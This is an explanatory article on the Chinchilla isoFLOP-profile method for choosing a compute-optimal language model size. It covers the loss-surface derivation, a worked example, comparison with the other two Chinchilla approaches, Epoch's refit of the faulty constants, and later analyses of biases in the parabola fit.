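# IsoFLOP profiles: the Chinchilla method for finding compute-optimal model size

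## How an isoFLOP profile finds the best model size

An isoFLOP profile is a curve that shows how a language model's final error depends on its size when every model on the curve is trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers use these profiles to choose the size of a large model before they train it. They train sets of small models at several modest compute budgets, find the best size at each budget, and extend the trend to a large budget that they can use only once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, presented the method as the second of three ways to find the best model size for a given budget, and it is often called "Approach 2". DeepMind checked the answer by training a model called Chinchilla, and the paper is now known by that name too.

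### One budget, two ways to spend it

A team planning a large training run usually knows its compute budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explanatory essay, gives the example of 64 Nvidia H100 chips running for a week at half their peak speed, which comes to about 1.9 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that make up the training. With this budget, the team can train a large model on relatively little text or a smaller model on more text. Runs at the largest scales cost too much to repeat, so the team needs to know the best model size before it starts.

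Three quantities describe the choice. The size of the model is its number of parameters, N, which are the weights that training adjusts. The amount of text is the number of training tokens, D, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The compute budget, C, is the total number of FLOPs. To a good approximation,

C ≈ 6ND.

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6N per token. The approximation ignores the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which grow with the length of the text the model reads at once. DeepMind's more exact count stayed within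 10 percent of 6ND across the model sizes it compared. By this formula, the team with 64 chips could train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 320 billion tokens, or a 20-billion-parameter model on half as many.

The loss, L, measures the model's error in predicting the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in ten. A split between N and D is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed C. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss, which they could treat as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text because their runs used fewer tokens than their corpus contained.

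### Why the curve has a valley

A simple formula, the loss surface, captures the trade-off:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Scaling cannot remove it, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is a penalty for limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The term B/D^β is a penalty for training on a limited number of tokens, D. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from the losses of trained models.

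The numbers in this section are calculated with constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the surface to data they read off one of DeepMind's charts. The constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

At a fixed budget, doubling N halves D. With Epoch's constants, this shrinks the size penalty by 21 percent and raises the data penalty by 29 percent. A very small model lacks the capacity to make full use of its training text, so its size penalty is large and its data penalty small, and doubling N reduces their sum. A very large model has too little training text to make full use of its capacity, so doubling N increases the sum. The bottom of the valley is the size in between at which a small increase in N lowers the size penalty by as much as it raises the data penalty.

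The formula gives a curve that has a single minimum and rises without limit on both sides. Real losses are bounded, because even a useless model has a finite error. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses an alternative surface that levels off at a finite ceiling but has the same U shape near the optimum. On the Chinchilla surface, the minimum moves toward larger models as the budget grows, and its loss falls toward E.

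The position of the minimum follows from a few lines of algebra, which also appear in the appendix to *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), a study that applies the same surface to chemistry. Since D = C/(6N), the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β.

The slope of this curve is zero where

αA·N^(−α−1) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1).

Multiplying both sides by N^(α+1) and solving for N gives

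N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β,

and therefore

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The matching number of tokens is whatever the budget has left to pay for:

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β).

The scaling exponents a and b, which add up to one, determine how fast the best model size and token count grow with compute. They depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, a tenfold increase in compute should increase parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2 each. If β is larger than α, parameters should grow faster than tokens, because the data penalty falls off faster and fewer extra tokens are needed. The constants A and B affect only G, which sets the level of the line. At the optimum, the two penalties generally differ, but multiplying each by its own exponent gives equal values, so one percent more parameters lowers the loss by as much as one percent fewer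 tokens raises it.

This result also holds for the formula in *Skaling* (2026), where the sum of the two penalties is raised to a power k before E is added. Raising the sum to a positive power does not change where it is smallest, so the optimum is the same for given values of A, B, α and β. Fitting this formula to data can still give different exponents, and therefore a different optimum.

### The procedure

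An isoFLOP experiment finds N_opt by locating the bottom of the valley directly, without first estimating the five constants. It uses compute budgets small enough to allow many runs.

Researchers first choose a set of compute budgets, spaced by ratios rather than equal steps. At each budget they train models of several sizes, and these runs together form the sampling grid. The budget and model size determine the number of training tokens. The grid must include models small enough and large enough that the loss rises at both ends of each budget's size range, and Hoffmann and colleagues made sure that theirs did.

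Each run also needs a learning-rate schedule that fits its length. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. DeepMind used a cosine schedule, which raises the rate to a peak early in training and then lowers it along a cosine curve, here to a tenth of the peak. Much of the improvement in loss comes late, as the rate falls. If the schedule extends well past the end of the run, training stops while the rate is still high, and the loss is higher than the model could have reached on the same amount of text. DeepMind found that the loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run.

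This matters for the profile because its runs differ so much in length, with a model half the size training on twice the tokens. If all the models shared one long schedule, the losses of the large models would be raised most, because their runs are short, and the minimum would shift toward models that are too small. Hoffmann and colleagues made this criticism of Kaplan and colleagues, who had used a single schedule throughout. It is less clear how much the decay affects the position of the minimum, as opposed to its depth. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that two other groups found that a constant learning rate without any decay still leads to the right ratio of tokens to parameters, although the losses are worse.

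Matching the schedule to the run takes a lot of compute, because each training length needs its own cosine run. The same 2024 paper describes a method that needs less: keep the learning rate constant for most of training, then lower it quickly over roughly the last fifth of the steps. A single long run can then supply several shorter ones, each made by returning to a saved intermediate state and starting the decline from there. With models of 33 to 360 million parameters, each trained at three lengths, this method reached about the same losses as separate cosine runs with half the compute. In an isoFLOP experiment, it would let one long run of a given model size contribute a point to several profiles.

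Once the runs are complete, the researchers plot final loss against the logarithm of N at each budget and fit a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, write it as

L = p·(log N)² + q·(log N) + r,

which has its lowest point at log N = −q/(2p). The logarithm is the natural scale here because the penalties respond to ratios of size. When α and β are close, it also makes the valley nearly symmetrical, as a parabola is. The parabola remains an approximation that holds best near the minimum.

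Each budget now has one value of N_opt. A power law becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the last step is to fit a line to log N_opt against log C. The slope is the exponent a, and the intercept corresponds to G in the derivation above. The slope of a second line, fitted to log D_opt against log C, is the exponent b. Predictions for a larger budget need both the slope and the intercept.

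DeepMind used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Training one model at each budget takes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in total, less than one percent of the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs used to train Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Training ten model sizes at each budget would still take only about 9 percent of Gopher's compute, and more than half of that would go to the largest budget.

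The slopes were a = 0.49 and b = 0.51, so tenfold more compute calls for a model about 3.1 times larger and about 3.2 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also refitted the exponents to 100 random samples, each with 80 percent of the data, and the middle 80 percent of the values for a ran from 0.462 to 0.534. That range is fairly wide for such a long extrapolation. Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest one in the profiles, and if both lines start from the same point at 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 1.5 in predicted model size at Gopher's budget. The central line predicts 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for that budget. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

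### A worked example

Suppose a team has a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs and tries models with 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 billion parameters. In a real experiment, the losses would come from training runs. Here they come from Epoch's surface, so we can compare the result with the exact answer from the formula for N_opt.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (L) |
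|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 119.0 billion | 85 | 0.318 | 0.185 | 2.3201 |
| 2.8 billion | 59.5 billion | 21 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 2.3055 |
| 5.6 billion | 29.8 billion | 5.3 | 0.196 | 0.308 | 2.3209 |

The smallest model pays mostly for its size and the largest mostly for its short training. Let x be the number of doublings from 2.8 billion parameters, so that the three models sit at −1, 0 and 1. The parabola through the three losses is then

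L = 2.3055 + 0.0004x + 0.0150x².

The curve's lowest point is at x = −0.0133, slightly left of the middle model. That corresponds to 2.77 billion parameters, and at that size the compute budget is enough to train on 60.1 billion tokens.

With these constants, the derivation gives G = 0.1196 and a = 0.5126, so the exact optimum is 2.78 billion parameters and 60.0 billion tokens, or 21.6 tokens per parameter. The parabola's estimate is off by well under one percent. Fitting a parabola requires at least three model sizes, and with only three, the curve passes through every point exactly. With more sizes, the researchers fit the parabola closest to all the points, which averages out some of the noise.

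Each profile gives one point on the line. On the same surface, the optimum at 10²⁰ FLOPs is 0.85 billion parameters and 19.5 billion tokens. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the best size by 3.26. The base-ten logarithm of 3.26 is 0.513, which is the slope a.

### How shallow the valley is

In the table, halving or doubling the model size changes the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of four but raises the loss by only about 0.015.

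The same mistake looks more serious when measured in compute, because at this scale loss falls slowly as budgets grow. On Epoch's surface, the part of an optimal model's loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178). An optimally sized model could therefore reach the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model with about 15 percent less compute, and that of the 5.6-billion-parameter model with 16 percent less. Earlier estimates are similar. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, using DeepMind's original constants, gives an example in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs 16 percent more compute to match an optimal one of 2.8 billion. Missing the best size by only 20 percent matters little by either measure, since it raises the loss by about 0.001, equivalent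 to roughly one percent of the compute.

In a flat valley, an error in model size raises the loss only a little, but the lowest point is harder to locate because random starting weights and data order make the loss vary between runs with the same settings. DeepMind trained five 1.1-billion-parameter models on different random subsets of its data and found a mean loss of 2.488 with a standard deviation of 0.0026. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports nearly the same standard deviation, 0.0027, for five runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens.

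The figure differs between experiments. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens varied by 0.0082. Kaplan and colleagues found a variation of around 0.05 in tests on a model of 3 million parameters, which would completely hide the valley in the table.

At DeepMind's noise level, the valley is clearly visible because its sides rise by almost six standard deviations. Noise of that size in all three losses would typically move the parabola's lowest point by about 4 percent in model size. With the larger noise of the 300-million-parameter models, the error on the same three-point grid would be about 14 percent. If the three sizes were only 25 percent apart, the outer models' losses would be just 0.0016 above the middle one's, which is less than the ordinary difference between two runs of the same model. In about three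 experiments out of ten, the fitted parabola would then open downward and have no lowest point. Spreading the sizes widely reduces the effect of noise, but the true curve follows a parabola less closely over a wider range.

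## Agreement and disagreement with the other two Chinchilla estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size from whole training curves (Approach 1) and from a direct fit of the loss surface (Approach 3). Neither method uses a parabola, so both offer a check on the isoFLOP result. Approach 1 closely matched it, but Approach 3 predicted much smaller optimal models at large budgets. An outside group found the reason two years later.

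### Approach 1: the lower envelope of training curves

Approach 1 uses the losses throughout each training run, whereas an isoFLOP profile uses only the final loss. DeepMind trained models of various sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. It trained each size four times, with training lengths that spanned a factor of 16 and a learning-rate schedule matched to each length. The researchers then smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to get a loss for each run at every compute value it passed through.

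They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. These points form the lower envelope of all the curves. Each point has a model size and a number of tokens, and a straight-line fit to the logarithms gives the exponents, as in Approach 2. The result was a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

The envelope largely avoids the inflated losses from before the learning rate has fallen, because all its points came from the last 15 percent of their runs. But the best size at each compute value must be one that DeepMind trained, so the estimate moves in jumps, whereas a parabola can place the minimum between two trained sizes. Neighbouring points also often come from the same run, so the 1,500 compute values provide far fewer than 1,500 independent observations.

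### Approach 3: a direct fit of the loss surface

Approach 3 fits the five constants of the loss surface to the final losses from both sets of runs, then calculates the exponent a from those constants. Because the surface predicts a loss for any combination of size and tokens, it also covers models that are deliberately not compute-optimal, such as a small model trained for longer to make it cheaper to run.

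"Best" needs a definition. For each run, let z be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the observed loss. DeepMind minimised the Huber loss of z, which Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, write as

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise.

The Huber loss squares errors smaller than δ, as ordinary least squares does, but counts larger errors only in proportion to their size, so a few unusual runs cannot dominate the fit. DeepMind set δ to 0.001, an error of about 0.1 percent of the loss. Repeated runs of its 1.1-billion-parameter model varied by roughly that much, so errors much larger than ordinary noise are treated as partial outliers. With a larger δ, the fitted surface followed the small runs too closely and predicted large ones poorly.

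No formula gives the minimum directly, so DeepMind searched for it with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine. From a starting guess, L-BFGS repeatedly adjusts the constants to reduce the objective, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature built from its recent steps. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. The objective can have several local minima, so the researchers ran L-BFGS from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best result.

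### A small gap in exponents, a large gap in size

The table gives DeepMind's three estimates. The ranges come from DeepMind's refits to random samples of the data, and the last column applies each estimate to Gopher's compute budget (5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs).

| Estimate | Exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Best size at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1, training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion |
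| Approach 2, isoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 63 billion |
| Approach 3, loss surface | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion |

The exponents of Approaches 1 and 3 differ by only 0.04, but the ratio between their predicted sizes grows by a factor of 10^0.04, or about 10 percent, with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where Approach 1 recommends 400 million parameters, the two predictions are about 7 percent apart. Gopher's budget is 30,000 times larger, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.5. Rounding in the exponents accounts for most of the remaining difference from the actual ratio of 67 to 40.

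The estimates also diverge at larger budgets. DeepMind projected that a one-trillion-parameter model would be compute-optimal at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOPs under Approach 1, 1.59 × 10²⁶ under Approach 2 and 5.65 × 10²⁶ under Approach 3. A laboratory following Approach 3 would therefore wait until it had more than four times the compute specified by Approach 1 before training a model of that size.

DeepMind attributed Approach 3's lower estimate to the greater influence of larger runs on its fit. The surface fitted runs below about 10²¹ FLOPs less well than larger ones, so the Huber loss gave them less weight and the larger runs determined most of the fit. DeepMind also fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the envelope from Approach 1, and found that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high budgets. A fit determined mostly by larger runs would therefore give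 a lower exponent and smaller models. If this explanation is right, Approach 3 might be the better guide to large budgets. DeepMind warned that it could still be overestimating the best size.

One detail did not fit. The published exponent for Approach 3, 0.46, lies outside its own range of 0.454 to 0.455.

### What Chinchilla's success could settle

DeepMind concluded that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. It built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, and training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion already meant repeating parts of the data.

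Gopher was four times larger than Chinchilla and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad set of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, but DeepMind gave this result less weight because a model trained on four times as much data is more likely to have seen the test passages.

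This was strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the numerical precision of the stored weights, the tokenizer and the mix of data. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and precision clearly beat Gopher's setup, so those two changes probably explain some of Chinchilla's advantage. A smaller experiment isolated model size better. At 10²¹ FLOPs, DeepMind trained one model near the size that Approach 1 recommended (2.80 billion parameters) and one near the size implied by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law (4.74 billion), with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

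Neither experiment shows which of the three Chinchilla estimates is most accurate. All three imply that Gopher was at least four times too large, and DeepMind did not train a 40-billion-parameter model at the same budget. Even that model might not have settled the question. Its predicted final loss is 0.0033 lower than a 70-billion-parameter model's on DeepMind's published loss surface, but 0.0035 higher on the surface that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted later. If large runs vary as much as DeepMind's 1.1-billion-parameter models did, two runs would typically differ by about that much by chance. The predicted loss for a model of Gopher's size is 0.037 higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's on the first surface and 0.019 higher on the second, and either gap would be easy to detect.

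The choice still matters in practice, because the smaller model needs a trillion more tokens to train and costs less to run afterwards.

### Epoch's replication of Approach 3

Approach 3 used the same runs as the other two approaches, so its different answer had to come from the formula or the fitting. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the fit in 2024. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed part of it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each point on the chart is a run, its position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. The chart is a vector graphic, which stores the exact position and colour of every point. Epoch recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs DeepMind reported.

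The losses are accurate only to about 0.01, because the colour scale has 256 steps. Epoch kept 240 points, leaving out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (all below 0.4) because their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute.

Epoch then followed DeepMind's fitting procedure, using the same surface, Huber loss and grid of starting guesses. It obtained an exponent of a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which is compatible with Approaches 1 and 2. Including the five outliers hardly changed the exponent (0.512) but raised its standard error to 0.032.

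The next table compares Epoch's constants with those printed in DeepMind's paper and with the more precise versions that Epoch found in comments in the paper's source files. The log likelihood measures how well each surface fits the 240 runs, and higher is better. The last two rows follow from the formula for N_opt.

| | DeepMind, as printed | DeepMind, more precise | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
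| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Log likelihood | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 59 | 18 |

Epoch put the ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter for the published fit and about 20 for its own refit. The ratio for the published fit depends on the budget and rounding, but it is always far from the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. With the refit, Approach 3 gives almost exactly the model that DeepMind built.

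Two separate errors produced the published numbers. One was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is the exponent of a very large number, this small change makes the data penalty 13 percent larger at 100 billion tokens, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Anyone who used the printed constants therefore got predictions that were too high for most runs. Rounding explains most of the poor fit, but not why DeepMind's own projection was 40 billion.

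The second error was in the search. DeepMind had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place, but it makes every slope and every improvement hundreds of times smaller, and L-BFGS stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold. If the surface misses a run's loss by half a percent, that run contributes only 0.0000045 to the objective. Over 400 such runs the sum is about 0.002, while the average is still 0.0000045. At this small scale, L-BFGS fell below its threshold and stopped before it reached the minimum. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the cause after Epoch published the first version of its analysis.

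The same fault explains the narrow range for a. DeepMind's refits to random samples also stopped early, so the constants stayed near their starting values and every sample gave almost the same answer. Epoch's 80 percent interval is about 50 times wider than DeepMind's. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 2,500 times as many runs as Epoch had, or roughly 600,000.

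Later work on the recovered data supports this account. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) started the search from DeepMind's published constants and ended up with nearly the same ones, but the full grid of starting guesses gave a better fit. A writer at the software blog *The Shape of Code* (2024) extracted the points again from the original file and at first got model sizes about 10 percent different from Epoch's. The difference depended on whether a line marked 40 billion parameters was at exactly 40 billion or at 39.6 billion. Another panel of the figure supported 39.6 billion, the value Epoch had assumed. The conclusion does not depend on this choice, because the alternative sizes still gave α and β of 0.33 and 0.37.

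DeepMind's explanation for the outlier is therefore largely unnecessary. The optimal model size may well grow more slowly at high compute budgets, but Approach 3 gives no separate evidence of this once its fit is run to convergence.

Epoch's replication corrects only Approach 3, although it is sometimes described as correcting the Chinchilla scaling law as a whole. Epoch did not train any models or refit the isoFLOP parabolas, and DeepMind's values for Approach 2 stand as published. Those values are now more credible, because two quite different analyses lead to nearly the same exponent. A new experiment would provide stronger support, since both analyses use DeepMind's runs and would share any flaw in how DeepMind trained its models.

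Epoch's fit is consistent with optimal ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs and above. Mlodozeniec and Frei have since found that surfaces fitting the recovered data about equally well can give very different predictions for larger models.

### Work that used the faulty constants

The error had little effect on Chinchilla itself, whose size also agreed with Approaches 1 and 2. It mattered more for later research that needed a formula for the loss, which only Approach 3 provides. Besiroglu and colleagues listed several examples, including some of Epoch's own work, and wrote that many of the results might need revision.

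The most prominent forecast on the list is Epoch's upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the method, which Epoch AI later used to build an interactive forecast of AI timelines. Epoch researchers had also used DeepMind's estimates to study the trade-off between training compute and inference compute, and to predict benchmark results from model and data size. Outside Epoch, the list includes Sardana and colleagues' study of the best model size when inference is taken into account, Faiz and colleagues' calculation of the carbon footprint of training, and the design of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama.

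The widely read blog post "chinchilla's wild implications", by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, also used the constants to illustrate the idea that developers might run out of training data. Epoch's refit weakens the numerical support for that argument. For a model of Chinchilla's size at Gopher's budget, limited data accounts for 63 percent of the avoidable loss (the part above E) under DeepMind's more precise constants, but 48 percent under Epoch's. More data would still reduce the loss, but by less than DeepMind's fit implied.

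### How much errors in model size matter

These fits all take each model's parameter count as given. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that these counts are ambiguous. The Chinchilla paper lists 50 models with their parameter counts and dimensions, such as the number and width of the layers. When Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, none of the 50 matched. The differences averaged 7.4 percent and reached 15.2 percent. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of the usual four, reproduced 44 of the 50.

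They then ran Epoch's fitting code with each of the three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 0.6 tokens per parameter with the standard formula and by 1.2 with the reported counts, but the uncertainty is too large to say which trend is right.

Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts to see what it would take to change the result. Multiplying all the counts by the same factor changed the level of the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters but not its trend, because the factor altered almost nothing in the fit except the constant A. Adding random errors to the counts made the estimate much less certain and raised the ratio.

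Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorted the fit more. Such an error can arise when researchers disagree about whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the vectors the model works with. Forty million extra parameters nearly double the size of the smallest model in the set but change the largest by less than 0.3 percent, so the error changes the shape of the fitted curve. As the error went from about 40 million parameters too few to 40 million too many, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The best ratio then rose or fell with compute instead of staying roughly constant. Errors that grew or shrank steadily with model size had a similar effect.

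These tests used Approach 3, but the same reasoning applies to isoFLOP profiles. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, the line through the minima moves up or down but keeps its slope. If the counts for small models are off by a larger percentage than those for big ones, the slope changes too, and the error in the recommended size grows with the compute budget.

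## Where the parabola fit goes wrong

The parabola fit can also move the line or change its slope, even if every loss and parameter count is exact. Czech and colleagues showed this by calculating noise-free losses from a known surface, for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs. They applied Approach 2 to these losses and compared its predictions with the true optimum. Approach 2 recovered the slope and intercept almost perfectly when α and β were equal and every grid was centred on the true minimum, but relaxing either condition produced an error.

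### A lopsided valley

Let w = ln(N/N_opt) be the distance from the best model size at one budget, and let P and Q be the size and data penalties at the optimum. The profile is then

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw).

At the optimum, αP and βQ have the same value, S. The curve's second derivative at w = 0 is S(α + β) and its third is S(β² − α²), so the ratio of the third to the second is β − α. A parabola's third derivative is zero. If α is larger than β, the curve is steeper on the small-model side, and the fitted parabola's minimum falls at too large a model size.

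The size of the shift depends on the width of the grid. Suppose the grid is centred on the optimum and runs from w = −h to w = h. A least-squares parabola cannot follow the cubic part of the curve, so it replaces w³ with the closest straight line, which is (3h²/5)·w for a dense, even grid. This tilts the parabola by S(β² − α²)h²/10 at w = 0. Dividing by the curvature S(α + β) gives the position of the false minimum:

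w_fit ≈ (α − β)h²/10.

With 15 points instead of a dense grid, the divisor is about 8.8, because the endpoints carry more weight.

Czech and colleagues used DeepMind's printed exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a grid that runs from one-sixteenth of the best size to 16 times the best size, h is 2.77 and the shift is 0.052. The estimated model is then 5.4 percent too large and, since the budget is fixed, the token count is 5.1 percent too low. For a grid that reaches only a factor of two each way, the token count is 0.3 percent too low. The simulations gave the same two figures. (The paper also reports an error of 4.1 percent for the wide grid, but that is the error in the logarithm of the intercept.)

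The formula for the shift does not include the compute budget, so if the grids are equally wide at every budget, every profile overestimates N_opt by the same factor. This raises the line of log N_opt against log C without changing its slope.

Near the optimum, an error of δ in ln N wastes a fraction of about (α + β)δ²/2 of the compute, which is less than 0.1 percent here. The printed exponents came from the fit that Epoch found faulty. With Epoch's exponents, which are closer together and in the opposite order, the same wide grid would make the token count about 1.6 percent too high.

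The error is larger when the exponents α and β are far apart, as they were in some studies of proteins and multimodal data. Czech and colleagues simulated a surface with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155. The parabola fit's token estimates were 14 percent too low with a grid reaching a factor of eight each way and 23 percent too low with a factor of 16. The 23 percent error would waste only about 2 percent of the compute.

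### Grids centred in the wrong place

Researchers don't know the optimum in advance, so they guess where to centre each grid. If they guess wrong, the fitted minimum shifts toward the grid's centre, even on a symmetrical surface. A real profile with similar exponents curves more sharply on its sides than at the bottom, whereas a parabola's curvature is constant. A parabola fitted mainly to one side is therefore too sharply curved, which puts its minimum too close to the grid's centre.

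The table shows the resulting errors in the predicted token count at 10²⁴ FLOPs, which Czech and colleagues calculated with DeepMind's printed exponents. In the third column, every grid is centred at three times the best token count. In the last column, the grid is centred at the best token count at the lowest budget, and the centre drifts to three times that count at the highest.

| Grid reach each way | Correct centre | Constant threefold offset | Drift to threefold offset |
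|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| 4 times | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| 8 times | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| 16 times | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

A wider grid increases the error from lopsidedness but reduces the error from a misplaced centre, because it covers more of the valley. With the widest grid and a constant offset, the error is near zero only because the two errors happen to cancel.

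A constant offset moves every estimated minimum by the same factor, so again only the intercept is wrong. A drifting offset moves the minima more at high budgets than at low ones, which changes the slope. On a symmetrical surface with the narrowest grid, the drift in the table raises the exponent b from 0.500 to about 0.504. The fitted line then overestimates the token count by about 3 percent at 10²¹ FLOPs and 6 percent at 10²⁴, and the error keeps growing with compute.

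Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in the profiles published by DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Some grids have more points on one side of the minimum than the other, and the imbalance varies between budgets. They judged this by eye and did not measure the offsets.

### The estimated cost for Llama 3

To estimate the effect such errors could have, Czech and colleagues read the isoFLOP data off a chart in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Their parabola fit gave b = 0.5368, matching the 0.537 that Meta reported. They also fitted the loss surface directly to the same points and extrapolated both results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the training budget of the largest Llama 3 model.

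Approach 2 gave a token count about 60 percent higher than the direct fit did, and therefore a smaller model. According to the fitted surface, an optimally sized model would reach the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that the extra compute would cost $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 per hour and runs at half its peak speed. Their estimate appears to use the chip's peak speed for sparse calculations, which is twice its peak for the dense calculations of ordinary training. At the dense rate, the cost would be about $2.8 million.

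This estimate compares one fit with another. Czech and colleagues did not train a model of either size at the full budget, so the waste is real only if the direct fit is right.

The biases above also explain little of the gap on their own. The surface fitted to the Llama 3 data has nearly equal exponents. When the researchers simulated an experiment on it, using narrow grids that drifted to a threefold offset, Approach 2 wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget, or $39,000. The same drift wasted 8.0 percent on a published surface for an audio and text model and 10.1 percent on one for a sparse multimodal model, whose exponents differ by a factor of nearly two.

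Most of the Llama 3 gap seems to come from particular runs. Czech and colleagues removed outliers and points that lay too far to one side of a profile's minimum, then dropped profiles whose curvature was not clearly positive. After that, Approach 2 gave nearly the same answer as the direct fit to the unfiltered data. So a parabola can work well on this dataset if the profiles are well centred and clearly curved. The same filtering worked less well on the Chinchilla data, where it reduced the estimated waste at Gopher's budget from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. The remaining disagreement could come from either method.

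### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the loss surface directly, as in Approach 3, but with a simpler search. Once α and β are fixed, the surface becomes

L = E + A·x + B·y, with x = N^(−α) and y = D^(−β).

For fixed α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares can find their best values in one step, with no starting guess. Only α and β need a search. The search tries a 32 × 32 grid of pairs, solves for the other three constants each time, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error. A local search then refines that pair. This technique is called variable projection, and a variant of the least-squares step prevents E, A and B from becoming negative.

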